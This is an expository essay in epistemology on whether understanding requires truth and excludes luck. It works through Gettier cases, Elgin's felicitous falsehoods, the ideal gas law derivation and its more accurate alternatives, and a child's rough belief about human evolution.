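# Whether understanding requires truth and excludes luck

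## Understanding, truth and luck: the terms of the debate

For most of the modern history of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, philosophers asked what a person needs in order to know a single fact. Towards the end of the twentieth century, a number of them started asking the same about understanding. They treat the two separately because a person can know a great deal about a subject and understand very little of it. Suppose one student of the American Civil War has memorised a long list of true sentences about dates, generals and the order of the battles. Another remembers fewer dates but sees how things connect, so she can explain why a naval blockade hurt a region that lived by exporting cotton, and can say roughly what would have changed without it. The first student has plenty of knowledge but little understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of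 Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, it is much harder to imagine a person who understands plenty but knows hardly anything.

So understanding seems to need knowledge, or something close to it. Nearly all philosophers accept that people can know only what is true, and that someone who is right merely by luck does not know, but they disagree about whether the same goes for understanding. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with assumptions they know to be false, and a reader might come to see how the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from a book that deserved no trust.

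### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 book on the value of knowledge did much to start the discussion, sorts understanding by grammar. Understanding that something is so, as in "I understand that we meet at two", means little more than knowing it, and philosophers mostly leave it aside. Understanding-why concerns why something is so, such as why a house burned down. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, such as the presidency, the Civil War or the behaviour of gases.

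Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, gives a reason to doubt that understanding why something happened is just ordinary knowledge of its cause. A woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and her coffee spills. You see it happen and tell a friend, who trusts you and now knows that the coffee spilled because of the knock. Strictly speaking, your friend could know this and still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm does not suggest that this happens often, since nearly everyone can fill in the rest about coffee and tables. His point is that filling it in takes extra mental work, and that someone who understands why the coffee spilled has done this work and sees what the spill depended on.

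On Grimm's account, understanding the New York subway is like understanding the spilled coffee on a larger scale. Both are systems whose parts depend on one another, and someone can know many facts about the subway without seeing those dependencies. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, goes further and proposes a way to reduce objectual understanding to explanatory understanding, which Kvanvig thinks is impossible. If Khalifa is right, what we conclude about understanding a house fire should also tell us something about understanding gases, but if Kvanvig is right, it may not.

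Both kinds come in degrees. A physics professor understands physics better than her student does, though the student understands some. One person can understand a subject better than another by having more true beliefs about it or fewer false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from this that if two people both understand a subject and differ only in how many mistakes they make about it, then a person can understand a subject while making some mistakes. Otherwise a recognised expert would lose her understanding by making one mistake on a minor point. But the fact that understanding comes in degrees does not settle how poor it can be before a person does not understand the subject at all.

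### Why knowledge needs truth and excludes luck

Philosophers call a state factive if a person can be in it only when its content is true. Knowledge is the standard example. As Hannon notes in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, nobody can know that the Titanic sank in 1912 unless it did. Everyday speech has apparent exceptions, such as when a man who got lost in a forest and survived says he "knew" he was going to die. Most philosophers take this as a vivid way of saying how sure he was, and few have given up the truth requirement because of it.

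True belief is not enough for knowledge, though. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a card player has to say which card lies on top of a freshly shuffled pack. He is fond of jacks, so he settles on the jack of hearts, which has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, and it is. His belief is true, but he plainly does not know which card it is. Plato made the same point with a jury that reaches the right verdict because a clever speaker swayed it.

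The obvious remedy is to require good reasons as well, and before 1963 most epistemologists did, defining knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963) refuted this definition in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. His argument starts from two modest assumptions. The first is that people are sometimes justified in believing something false. The second is that if you are justified in believing one claim and validly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing that one too. Someone could therefore have strong evidence for a falsehood and deduce from it a consequence that is true for some reason he knows nothing about.

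In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man driving through the country sees what looks exactly like a sheep in a field and tells his son that there is a sheep there. The animal is a big dog whose owner has clipped it to look like a sheep, but a real sheep is grazing in the same field, hidden by trees. The man's belief is true, and he has good reason for it, since nearly everything that looks exactly like a sheep in a field is a sheep. But he does not know that there is a sheep there. Almost all epistemologists give that verdict on such cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*.

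*In Gettier's wake* sets out one natural diagnosis, that the man reasoned from the false premise that the dog he saw was a sheep. Perhaps, then, knowledge is justified true belief that does not depend on any falsehood. An example from Brian Skyrms challenges this proposal. Pete strikes a match of a brand that has always lit for him, believing that it will light. This match is defective, and friction alone could never light it, but a freak burst of radiation sets it off at that instant. Pete reasoned only from truths, but he was right by luck.

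Many philosophers have therefore tried to define luck in believing directly. Duncan Pritchard wrote in 2005 that a true belief is lucky if, formed in the same way, it would have been false in most of the ways things might easily have gone. Others define luck by lack of control, and there is no settled view. Pritchard's definition leads to two terms that are easily confused, safety and reliability. A belief is safe if, formed in the way it was, it could not easily have been false. The reliability of a source or method is the share of its results that are true. A reliable method can therefore produce an unsafe belief. Judging animals by their looks is reliable, but if the hidden sheep had wandered through a gap in the hedge, the driver would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

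In both the field and the match, something goes wrong between the belief and the fact, but a coincidence makes the belief true anyway. Philosophers call this intervening luck, or Gettier luck. In environmental luck, nothing goes wrong, but the person's surroundings could easily have misled her. The distinction plays almost no part in the traditional account of knowledge, because most of its defenders think either kind of luck prevents knowledge, but it is important in the debate about understanding.

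### Belief, acceptance, coherence and intelligibility

To decide whether understanding tolerates falsehood, we first need to know what attitude a person takes to the falsehood. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Dellsén borrows a distinction between belief and acceptance from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the subject comes up. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in some context, whether or not one feels that it is true. Belief and acceptance usually go together, but a defence lawyer may accept, for the purposes of her work, that her client is innocent without believing it.

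Dellsén thinks acceptance without belief is enough for understanding. He imagines Carrie, a physicist in a world where string theory is true, who uses the theory to explain physical phenomena as well as any believer could. She has doubts about its methods and does not feel that it is even approximately true, but Dellsén judges that she understands the fundamental structure of her world. Hannon replies that Carrie understands the structure of her world but does not believe that string theory explains that structure, so her case does not show that someone can understand a thing without believing that very thing. His reply has some force against Dellsén's claim that understanding needs no belief. It does not affect another use of the distinction between acceptance and belief, which matters more for the argument about truth. A scientist who knowingly accepts a false assumption for the sake of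 a calculation does not thereby hold a false belief, so a model can contain a falsehood that none of its users believe.

Claims cohere when they support and explain one another. Kvanvig, among others, thinks that these connections are what a person grasps when she understands a subject. But claims can cohere without being true, as they do in the plot of a good detective novel, so a separate term is needed for seeing how a set of claims fit together, whether or not they are true. Wayne Riggs calls this intelligibility, and Grimm has called it subjective understanding.

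No one denies that people often have a sense that a subject fits together, or that they can have it while completely wrong. The dispute is over whether this sense counts as understanding. Ordinary speech suggests that it doesn't, since people take back claims to understanding. A student who gets a bad mark says that she *thought* she understood the subject, which would be odd if the sense that it fitted together had been enough. That sense is also a poor guide to whether someone understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be badly wrong.

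People can also, uncontroversially, understand a theory that is false or that they reject. A creationist may understand the theory of evolution perfectly well, as Hannon observes, and a sceptic may understand astrology, including which star signs are supposed to make a good couple. The dispute is about whether anyone can understand the world by means of a false theory.

### The two questions and the answers on offer

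Does understanding tolerate falsehood, and if so, where? The "where" matters because a falsehood can sit in more than one place. Doyle, Egan and colleagues (2019), in *Non-factive Understanding*, separate the object of understanding, which is the thing someone understands, from its basis, the claims by which she understands it. Their own dispute concerns falsehood in the basis. Philosophers have given four main answers:

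- Strict factivists think that every claim in the basis must be true. Doyle and colleagues know of no philosopher writing on understanding and the gas law who goes this far.
- Moderate factivists, Kvanvig among them, think that the central beliefs must be true and the peripheral ones may be false.
- Quasi-factivists think that a falsehood may give understanding, but that dropping it or replacing it with something more accurate always gives better understanding.
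- Non-factivists think that some falsehoods give understanding no worse than a more accurate replacement would.

The labels vary between papers; Hannon, for example, calls Kvanvig's view "quasi-factive". Catherine Elgin, the most prominent critic of the truth requirement, argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023) that science uses models, idealizations and distortions to make sense of its subjects, so objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs. That conclusion alone rules out strict factivism but not the other three positions. Her wider view goes further, and Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, describes it as non-factive.

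The other question is whether understanding survives luck that destroys knowledge. Here too the answers run from strict to permissive:

- It does not: Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that Gettier cases defeat it too.
- It survives some luck: Pritchard thinks that environmental luck leaves understanding intact and intervening luck does not.
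- It survives both: for Kvanvig, an accurate grasp that fits the person's own evidence is enough, however she came by that evidence.
- The question assumes too much: Hannon doubts that environmental luck destroys even knowledge, in which case it cannot set the two apart.

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Grimm thinks, it requires truth and excludes luck to whatever extent knowledge does. Philosophers who deny this can still accept one requirement without the other. Kvanvig, for example, requires central beliefs to be true but allows luck.

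### Why the argument runs through cases

Gettier's paper also set the method for this debate. He refuted a definition of knowledge by describing someone who meets all its conditions but does not know. Philosophers of understanding also test their definitions with counterexamples, which can show that a definition is too strict or too loose. A definition that requires every belief to be true is too strict, because it implies that an expert with one small error understands nothing. A definition that requires only that an event make sense to the person concerned is too loose. Grimm's counterexample is a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and concludes that he himself caused the fall. His friends and family play along with his delusion because they think it kinder, so he even has some evidence for it. His explanation makes sense to him, but he has no idea why the stranger fell. A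 theorist faced with such a case must either change the definition or deny the verdict.

People disagree about whether someone can understand why something is so without knowing it, which makes it easier to deny that they can. Alison Hills describes a student who concludes from a good history book that Napoleon was a great general and can explain why. A teacher whom the student thinks extremely trustworthy then tells him that Napoleon was not a great general, purely out of dislike for Napoleon. The student ignores the teacher. Hills finds it natural to say that he still understands why Napoleon was great but clearly no longer knows it. Hannon does not share this judgement, and finds it just as natural to say that the student cannot understand what he does not know. Hetherington (2016) reports in *Gettier problem* that philosophers now question even the standard judgements about Gettier cases.

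Cases are still useful, but a verdict that both sides share, like the one about the psychic, should count for much more than one that only a theory's supporters report. Details also matter, since a small change in who believed what can reverse the judgement. According to Doyle and colleagues, the case philosophers have discussed most in the debate over truth is a derivation in physics, and it starts from an assumption that is false of every actual gas.

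## The ideal gas law: understanding from assumptions known to be false

The ideal gas law links four things that anyone can measure about a gas in a closed container: its pressure P, its volume V, its temperature T (counted from absolute zero) and the number N of particles in it. The law is

PV = NkT

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which is the same for every gas. If you squeeze a gas into half the space and keep its temperature steady, its pressure doubles. Chemists count particles in moles and write PV = nRT, which comes to the same thing because Nk equals nR.

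Experimenters found the ideal gas law by measurement. Physicists now also derive it from statistical mechanics, which explains the bulk behavior of matter by what its particles do. Their derivation starts from an assumption that none of them believes. Doyle and colleagues go through it in more detail than earlier philosophers did because they think people have talked past one another about where the falsehood is.

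### From the partition function to the law

A gas can be in an enormous number of microscopic states, each with some energy E. At temperature T the relative probability of a state is e^(−E/kT), so states of high energy are less likely than states of low energy. Adding up these weights over all the states gives the partition function:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Roughly, Z measures how many states are available to the gas. If physicists can work out the sum, they can use Z to calculate the gas's pressure, energy and many other properties. The sum is very hard to work out for a real gas because the particles attract and repel one another, so the energy of each depends on where all the others are.

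Now suppose that the particles do not interact at all. The energy of the whole gas is then just the energies of the separate particles added together. Since e raised to a sum is a product, the huge sum over states of the gas splits into N identical small sums, one per particle. A particle has twice as many states open to it in a container twice the size, so each small sum is V multiplied by some function of temperature, f(T). Multiplying N of these together gives

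Z = V^N f(T)^N / N!

The division by N! is there because the particles are identical, and swapping two of them does not produce a new state.

The logarithm of Z is N ln V plus terms that do not contain V, so it changes with volume at the rate N/V. The free energy of the gas is −kT ln Z, and the pressure is the rate at which the free energy falls as the volume grows. So P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

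The assumption that molecules do not affect one another matters at exactly one step of the derivation, where it allows physicists to split the sum. Without it or a replacement, they get no further than the partition function. The assumption is plainly false, since real molecules attract one another at a distance and repel one another close up. Doyle and colleagues even call it internally inconsistent. Pressure and temperature are well defined only for a gas in equilibrium, and a gas reaches equilibrium because its molecules trade energy when they collide. If they never affected one another, each would keep its speed. "Inconsistent" may be a little strong, since molecules can also trade energy with the walls of the container. But in an ordinary gas, equilibrium comes about mainly through the collisions that the derivation ignores.

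The assumption is not part of the law, though, since the law does not mention molecules. Elgin blurred this distinction in 2007 when she described the law as being about a gas of dimensionless, spherical molecules that do not attract each other. Moti Mizrahi, a quasi-factivist, replied by defending the law, which he thinks gives part of the truth about gases. Doyle and colleagues think this misses the point. In their terms, the law is the object of understanding, and the assumptions about molecules belong to the basis of that understanding. Two people can agree that the law is very nearly true of the nitrogen in a room and still disagree about whether a false claim about molecules helps anyone understand why it is.

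### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

Elgin calls an assumption like this one a felicitous falsehood. Its falsity is no defect, because the assumption helps people see something about gases that they would otherwise miss. She set out the idea in a 2004 paper, *True Enough*, developed it in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), and later wrote a book also called *True Enough*. Physicists have had more accurate equations since the nineteenth century, but they still use the ideal gas law and do not regard the ideal gas as a stopgap.

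Elgin makes clear in *Replies* (2020) that she wants scientists to accept the assumption, not to believe it. She also counts anything not entirely true as false, so some felicitous falsehoods are very nearly true and others are far from true.

According to Elgin, a false model can teach us about real gases through exemplification, by which she means that the model displays a feature it shares with its target. A colour card in a paint shop displays its colour, so a customer can tell what her wall would look like. The card also has a weight, but it isn't a sample of that weight, and nobody expects the wall to share it. Similarly, the ideal gas model is a sample of how pressure depends on volume and temperature, and real gases at low pressure share this dependence almost exactly. The absence of forces between its molecules is more like the card's weight, a feature the model has but isn't a sample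 of.

Elgin's definition of understanding, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, limits which falsehoods understanding can involve. On her definition, to understand a topic is to endorse, on reflection, a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and allows non-trivial inferences about the topic. She also requires the network to be at least as reasonable as any available alternative.

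A felicitous falsehood is also useful only within limits. Physicists sometimes treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid and sometimes as having a rigid shell. Each model helps with some questions, but combining them produces nonsense, whereas literal truths can always be combined into another truth. Elgin grants that truth has this advantage, and it is one of her reasons for calling useful models false rather than stretching the word "true" to cover them.

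### Falsehood, provision and parity

That a false assumption helps does not yet show that a true one wouldn't help more. Doyle and colleagues therefore define non-factivism by three conditions. There must be some claim, and some object of understanding, such that:

- Falsehood: the claim is false.
- Provision: accepting the claim provides understanding of the object.
- Parity: dropping the claim, or accepting something more accurate instead, would not give better understanding of that object.

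Without the parity condition, non-factivism would be too easy to establish. Copernicus's circular orbits were false and gave some understanding of the planets, but Kepler's ellipses gave more, and a quasi-factivist can accept that. To meet the parity condition, a false account need only give as much understanding as a truer one. One such example is enough to refute quasi-factivism, because quasi-factivism is a claim about all cases.

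Some philosophers dispute that the gas derivation meets even the falsehood condition. John Greco compares idealizations with ordinary loose talk. We say that someone knows it is three o'clock when it is really 3:01, because three o'clock is true enough. Similarly, people who understand the gas law may rely on the truth that "particles do not interact" is approximately true. Doyle and colleagues reply that the gas case has no comparably small error, since it is not the case that only a few particles interact.

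This reply seems too hasty. The forces between molecules fall off steeply with distance, so in a thin gas their potential energy is tiny compared with the molecules' kinetic energy, and physicists can calculate how tiny. The better reply is that an approximate truth is still strictly false, and that Greco has not shown that anyone would understand the law better by using the hedged version in the derivation.

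For the provision condition, Doyle and colleagues offer four "cognitive goods" as marks of understanding. Calculations get easier, which keeps the main factors in view. Physicists can set the interactions to zero and still recover the law, which vividly shows that interactions are irrelevant to it. The derivation also explains the law and gives physicists a pattern for building new models.

Their most striking example of a new model is liquid helium, which becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, when cooled far enough. If physicists treat the liquid as a quantum gas whose atoms do not interact, they can calculate that a large share of the atoms should drop into the same lowest state at 3.3 kelvin. The measured transition comes at 2.17 kelvin, so the calculated temperature is about 50 per cent too high, but the model is right that a transition occurs. The assumption that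 atoms packed together in a liquid do not interact is not even approximately true, so Greco's strategy does not work here.

Doyle and colleagues add that a more accurate starting point does not entail the transition. That is doubtful, because physicists have simulated liquid helium with the forces between its atoms included, and the transition appears close to the measured temperature. The helium case shows that a wildly false assumption can lead people to something important, but not that the more accurate treatment gives no better understanding of helium.

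Explanation also seems to require truth, because it is close to incoherent to say "The house burned down because of faulty wiring, but the wiring wasn't faulty". Doyle and colleagues answer that this may be a rule for everyday explanations only, since scientists regularly use idealizations and may mean something different by "because". They also point out that the derivation meets the requirements of leading theories of explanation, in that a different equation would have followed if the energies in the partition function had been different.

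But a physicist asked why the air in a room obeys the law would say that its molecules interact too weakly at that density to matter, which is true. She would hardly offer the false assumption that they don't interact as the cause.

### More accurate equations

The parity condition is the hard part of the argument. In its favour, Doyle and colleagues note that physicists have not abandoned the assumption as they abandoned Ptolemy's astronomy, but admit that this is far from conclusive. The question is then whether replacing the assumption with something more accurate gives a better understanding of the law.

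Mizrahi thinks it does, and appeals to the van der Waals equation:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

In the van der Waals equation, the constant a accounts for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. Both differ from gas to gas, and setting them to zero gives the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation holds over a wider range of temperatures and pressures than the ideal gas law, and it explains why real gases deviate from that law.

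Doyle and colleagues reply that Mizrahi has changed the subject, since someone who moves to the van der Waals equation changes both the basis of their understanding and its object. A better account of one thing need not be a better account of another, even a very similar one. Two patients with identical symptoms, except that one gets a mild rash in hot weather, may have different diseases.

A quasi-factivist might say that understanding also improves when its object becomes more accurate, but Doyle and colleagues think this conflicts with scientific practice. It would make every equation for gases a step toward the most accurate one, yet scientists who already have that equation keep inventing others. The Redlich–Kwong equation, for use above a gas's critical temperature, has two constants fitted to measurements, and another equation has eight. This objection is weaker than the one about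 changing the subject, because engineers may want a fitted equation for its speed and adequate accuracy, whether or not it helps them understand anything.

The most accurate equation, the virial expansion, creates a more serious problem, because physicists can derive the ideal gas law itself from it. Written per mole, with v for the volume that one mole takes up, it is

PV/nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + D/v³ + …

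B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from triplets, and so on, and each depends on the gas and the temperature. When the gas is thin, v is large and every term after the 1 becomes very small, leaving PV = nRT. This is the same law as before, but reached without assuming that molecules don't interact, so one can see why the false assumption works.

Some numbers help here. At 25 °C and 1 atmosphere a mole of gas takes up about 24,500 cubic centimetres, and at 10 atmospheres about 2,450. Published tables of measured coefficients put B near −5 cubic centimetres per mole for nitrogen and near −123 for carbon dioxide at this temperature. Dividing B by the volume gives the size of the first correction:

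| Gas | B (cm³ per mole) | B/v at 1 atm | B/v at 10 atm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | about −5 | −0.02% | −0.2% |
| Carbon dioxide | about −123 | −0.5% | −5% |

The minus signs mean that attraction between the molecules outweighs repulsion, so the gas occupies slightly less volume than an ideal gas would. The false assumption causes an error of one part in five thousand for nitrogen at room temperature and pressure. For carbon dioxide at ten atmospheres the error is one part in twenty, which is large enough to matter when designing a gas cylinder.

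Doyle and colleagues have two answers to the virial derivation. One is that it needs an idealization as well. To get the exact law from the expansion, physicists must let the volume and the number of particles go to infinity while the density stays fixed, and no real gas is infinite. (They note that John Norton denies that this limit is an idealization at all, and that Robert Batterman disagrees with him.)

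That answer works only if we want to understand the exact law, which no actual gas obeys. For the nitrogen in a room, PV is within about 0.02 per cent of nRT, and this follows from the expansion because the correction is small. Deriving the expansion involves treating the number of molecules as very large, but a litre of air contains about 10²² of them.

Doyle and colleagues also answer by comparing the two derivations point by point. The derivation without interactions makes calculation easier. It also shows more clearly *that* interactions are irrelevant, while the virial derivation shows more clearly *why* they are. Both explain the law and help with new models, though the idealized versions came first. Doyle and colleagues call the verdict mixed, perhaps slightly in favour of non-factivism, which is enough for a tie.

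How convincing this is depends on how narrowly we define the object of understanding. Someone who has only the simple derivation can't say why nitrogen fits the law about 25 times better than carbon dioxide does, since the derivation is identical for every gas, or at what pressure to stop trusting the law. Knowing where a law holds, and why it fails elsewhere, looks like part of understanding that law, though a non-factivist can insist that these are further objects of understanding. It is also odd to make physicists choose between the two derivations, since a physicist who has both has the quick calculation and the reason it works, and surely understands the law better than a colleague with only one.

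### What the false part adds

Michael Strevens interprets the assumption so that it isn't false. He distinguishes factors that make a difference to an event from factors that are merely present. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also make the glass vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether the window breaks. On his reading, a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero is claiming that they make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law, the part of the gas law that relates pressure to volume, not that there are no such forces. That claim is true for nitrogen in a room. For carbon dioxide at ten atmospheres, it depends on whether a 5 per cent error counts as approximately obeying the law.

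Philosophers disagree about whether Strevens thinks understanding requires truth. Doyle and colleagues count him as a non-factivist, because he thinks idealized explanations can be as good as strictly true ones, or better. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, lists him among those sympathetic to a strictly factive view. Both readings make sense, because the sentence a physicist writes down is false but what Strevens thinks she means by it is true. Doyle and colleagues reconcile the two by saying that she accepts that the particles do not interact and believes that their interactions make no difference.

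Strevens's account makes idealizations harmless. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, goes further and argues that scientists *ought* to leave details out, because too much information hides the pattern. Her example is water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and neglect gravity. This simplification shows that very different liquids take the same shape at the breaking point. According to Elgin, someone who solved the full equations for each liquid and each tap would have no reason to notice the common shape. She says that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand fluids, so she doesn't think such models merely compensate for limited minds.

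God probably wouldn't need the falsehood, because it is true that many liquids break off in the same shape despite their other differences, and that interactions hardly matter in thin gases. Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, builds her view on this point. She agrees that some falsehoods help because of the specific way they are false. But she thinks they only enable understanding, and that its content consists of the truths people extract with their help. Ross also thinks that people can recover true beliefs from inaccurate models, and uses this to defend strict factivism.

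Elgin doubts that anyone can extract the truths from the model, because scientists who reach a truth only through the model seem to lose their reason to believe it once they discard the model. She concludes that the falsehoods are part of the understanding, and that we understand in terms of our models, not despite them. Rice's *Models Don't Decompose That Way* similarly argues that idealizations usually distort a model throughout, so nobody can sort it into accurate and inaccurate parts.

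These worries are serious for some models, but the gas law is a poor example. Physicists can write the full partition function as the ideal one multiplied by a correction for the interactions, which separates the two cleanly. The virial expansion also gives them a reason, independent of the false assumption, to believe the extracted truth. Elgin's argument is stronger where no one has a workable accurate treatment, which isn't true of the ideal gas, her most famous example.

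Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, accepts that understanding consists of truths but thinks that getting truths out of a model is not enough. He imagines a community that explains human behaviour by astrology and, by a fluke, gets correct explanations. Its members extract truths from a false model, as physicists do, but they understand nothing. Spagnesi says that physicists also compare the model systematically with real gases. They divide the measured PV by nRT and see how far the result is from 1. At 25 °C, nitrogen stays fairly close to 1 below about 200 bar. At −100 °C it falls well below 1, which leads physicists to look for the attraction between its molecules. The ideal gas is thus a standard of comparison, and departures from it are as informative as matches. The false model therefore remains useful even to someone who has the virial expansion,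 which is itself written as a series of corrections to the ideal law.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) make the most direct attack on felicitous falsehoods in *Idealizations and Understanding*. They argue that the false part of an idealization adds only convenience. Assuming that particles do not interact makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what is irrelevant, but with more effort people can get every truth about the gas law from the virial expansion. The assumption leads to the right conclusion only because it agrees with the accurate derivation. If the interaction terms had not dropped out of the virial expansion, a physicist who set them to zero would have wrongly concluded that they were irrelevant. So only the approximately true part of the idealization is valuable for understanding.

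Sullivan and Khalifa object to the idea that a false assumption aids understanding merely by drawing attention to the right thing, since prejudice and illusion can make things stand out just as well. They also imagine people who must pretend that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein in order to see that his IQ is irrelevant to gases. The pretence would help these people reach a truth, but it would be silly to say it had any value for knowledge or understanding.

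Khalifa was one of the four philosophers who wrote the defence of non-factivism, but in a footnote to his paper with Sullivan he withdraws its assumption that easier calculation and salience have epistemic value. The retraction came out in January 2019, before the defence itself was published. It considerably weakens the defence, because ease of calculation was the only point on which the false assumption clearly did better, and its advantage in showing *that* interactions are irrelevant was an advantage in salience. Without these, the two derivations do equally well on explanation and on new models, and only the virial derivation shows why interactions are irrelevant. So the parity condition fails, and quasi-factivism survives the example.

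Potochnik rejects this approach in *Abandoning Veritism*. She argues that understanding is a state of a person, so an explanation can improve by becoming easier for people to grasp as well as by becoming more accurate. False assumptions help people grasp an explanation by removing detail that would hide the pattern. She thinks this explains why physicists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available, and why they use the van der Waals equation for some purposes and the ideal law for others. She still requires a model as a whole to be roughly accurate, and she claims only that her opponents' position leaves these practices unexplained, not that it is untenable.

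Sullivan and Khalifa explain the habits by convenience. They distinguish understanding a phenomenon from finding a model legible, and grant that people may need a legible model before they can understand anything through it. A reader with poor eyesight may need large print to understand a book, but the size of the letters isn't part of what he understands. Elgin would rather compare idealized models to calculus, which extended what physicists could think about and which nobody regards as a crutch. The comparison supports her claim that models extend what we can think about, but a derivative isn't a falsehood, so the comparison doesn't show that models do this because they are false.

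### Whether only truth has epistemic value

Veritism, the view that truth is what ultimately matters in inquiry, lies behind much of this. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, wrote that people's dominant epistemic goal is "to obtain true belief, plain and simple". If veritism is right, useful falsehoods can be valuable only as a means to true beliefs. Elgin thinks this gives science too little credit, because scientists willingly sacrifice truths for system and explanatory power. She says general relativity is valuable both as a springboard for more research and in itself, for the understanding of the physical world it embodies.

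Non-factivists do not have to follow Elgin in rejecting veritism. Doyle and colleagues argue that non-factivism is compatible with veritism, because a false basis can be a means to understanding, while the understanding is valuable for the truths in it, such as the truth that interactions are irrelevant at low density. In *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, Le Bihan proposes reading Elgin herself this way, with felicitous falsehoods as valuable instruments. Elgin rejects this reading. She argues that a model that leaves out everything irrelevant has moved away from the truth about the phenomenon, and that correcting it would bring back the irrelevant details that got in the way of understanding.

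Her reply conflates leaving something out with saying something false. A veritist can distinguish the two, as she does herself in the 2022 paper when she remarks that the truth is never the whole truth. He doesn't have to want every truth about every molecule in the room. He can want the true claim that interactions hardly matter there, and welcome any assumption that helps him reach it, as long as he doesn't believe the assumption. No physicist believes it, so the gas law is an easier case for veritists than one in which someone understands something through a falsehood she sincerely believes.

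## The child who says humans descended from apes: how much falsehood understanding allows

Children sincerely believe many of the falsehoods they learn from, unlike physicists who use the gas law. Much of what a teacher tells a seven-year-old is only roughly right, but the child usually seems better off for having heard it.

In a 2007 example quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin describes a second grader whose understanding of human evolution has, as a central strand, the belief that human beings descended from apes. On the more sophisticated account, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor "who was not, strictly speaking, an ape", so the child is wrong about a central point. Yet she has some grasp of evolution, and Elgin thinks her belief is clearly better than the belief that humans did not evolve. (In a 2017 version, which Ross quotes,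 Elgin compares it with the belief that humans evolved from butterflies.) Elgin adds that science teaching normally starts with rough descriptions and refines them later. If such a child understands something about human evolution, Kvanvig is wrong to require true central beliefs.

Elgin's usual defence of useful falsehoods does not cover this child, because Elgin expects people to know which of the claims they accept are literally true. The child believes what she was told without knowing that it is only roughly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the ape story is a helpful fiction, like the gas law, and that teachers present it as one. Some teachers may do so, but second-grade teachers probably don't.

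### Whether the belief is false

The child may be right, contrary to what Elgin assumes. Biologists now mostly group animals by descent, so that a group consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. On this classification, the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was itself an ape, because it lived after the line leading to gibbons, which are also apes, had branched off. The child's sentence is then true. Humans are also still apes, as Elgin's phrase "the other great apes" implies.

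Many teachers still treat the claim that humans descended from apes as a mistake. Education Week (2011) described teachers and scientists who were trying to dispel misconceptions about evolution, and gave this claim as an example. They probably worry that people hear "apes" and think of the chimpanzees and gorillas alive today. In LibreTexts' *Misconceptions about Human Evolution*, an experienced teacher objects to the familiar picture of six increasingly upright figures walking in a line because it implies that humans evolved from chimpanzees. So whether Elgin's second grader believes something false depends on what the child means by "apes", and she may not mean anything very definite.

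An example from Linda Zagzebski avoids this problem because it involves a wrong number, which no choice of names can make right. Someone believes that objects in a vacuum accelerate towards the earth at 32 feet per second per second. The figure ignores the pull of everything except the earth, so the belief is not strictly true. But Zagzebski thinks that, because our minds are limited, believing it gives us more understanding for most purposes than believing the far more complicated truth would.

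The belief that a falling object accelerates at 32 feet per second per second is false, but close to the truth. The moon and the sun change the acceleration by only one or two parts in ten million. Rounding introduces a much larger error, since the true figure at sea level ranges from about 32.09 at the equator to 32.26 at the poles. Even so, the rounded figure gives 2.5 seconds for a fall of 100 feet, and a more accurate one gives 2.493. A factivist can say that here people need only believe that the acceleration is *about* 32, which is true.

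So Elgin's case may not involve a falsehood, and Zagzebski's involves a tiny one. A better test is a child who believes that humans descended from chimpanzees like the ones in the zoo. That belief is false however biologists use the word "ape", and the error is not small.

### What the four positions imply about her

A strict factivist has to say that the child does not understand human evolution, but by that standard hardly anyone understands anything. In Rancourt (2014), *Better understanding through falsehood*, Sally is an expert who is wrong about a minor part of the circulatory system of bats but "by any sane standard" understands it. Ross defends a more lenient factivism, on which only true beliefs make up a person's understanding, but she can have false ones alongside them. On his view, the child understands as much as her true beliefs allow.

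Kvanvig's moderate factivism gives the right result for Sally, whose mistake is peripheral. It also implies that the child, whose mistake is central, does not understand human evolution.

Wayne Riggs thinks that a person can understand a topic despite some false central beliefs, but that the truer her beliefs are, the better she understands. On his view, the child understands a little. As Ross points out, a single sentence is either true or false, with no degrees in between. Degrees of truth must therefore belong to a whole body of beliefs, which can be truer because it contains more truths or because its falsehoods are closer to the truth.

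Zagzebski tends towards the most permissive position, that someone might understand a subject without any true beliefs about it. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, call this "weak factivity", though it hardly requires truth. If this position is right, the child understands human evolution, and a child with a well-worked-out story about butterflies might understand human evolution just as well.

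### Why understanding needs some truth

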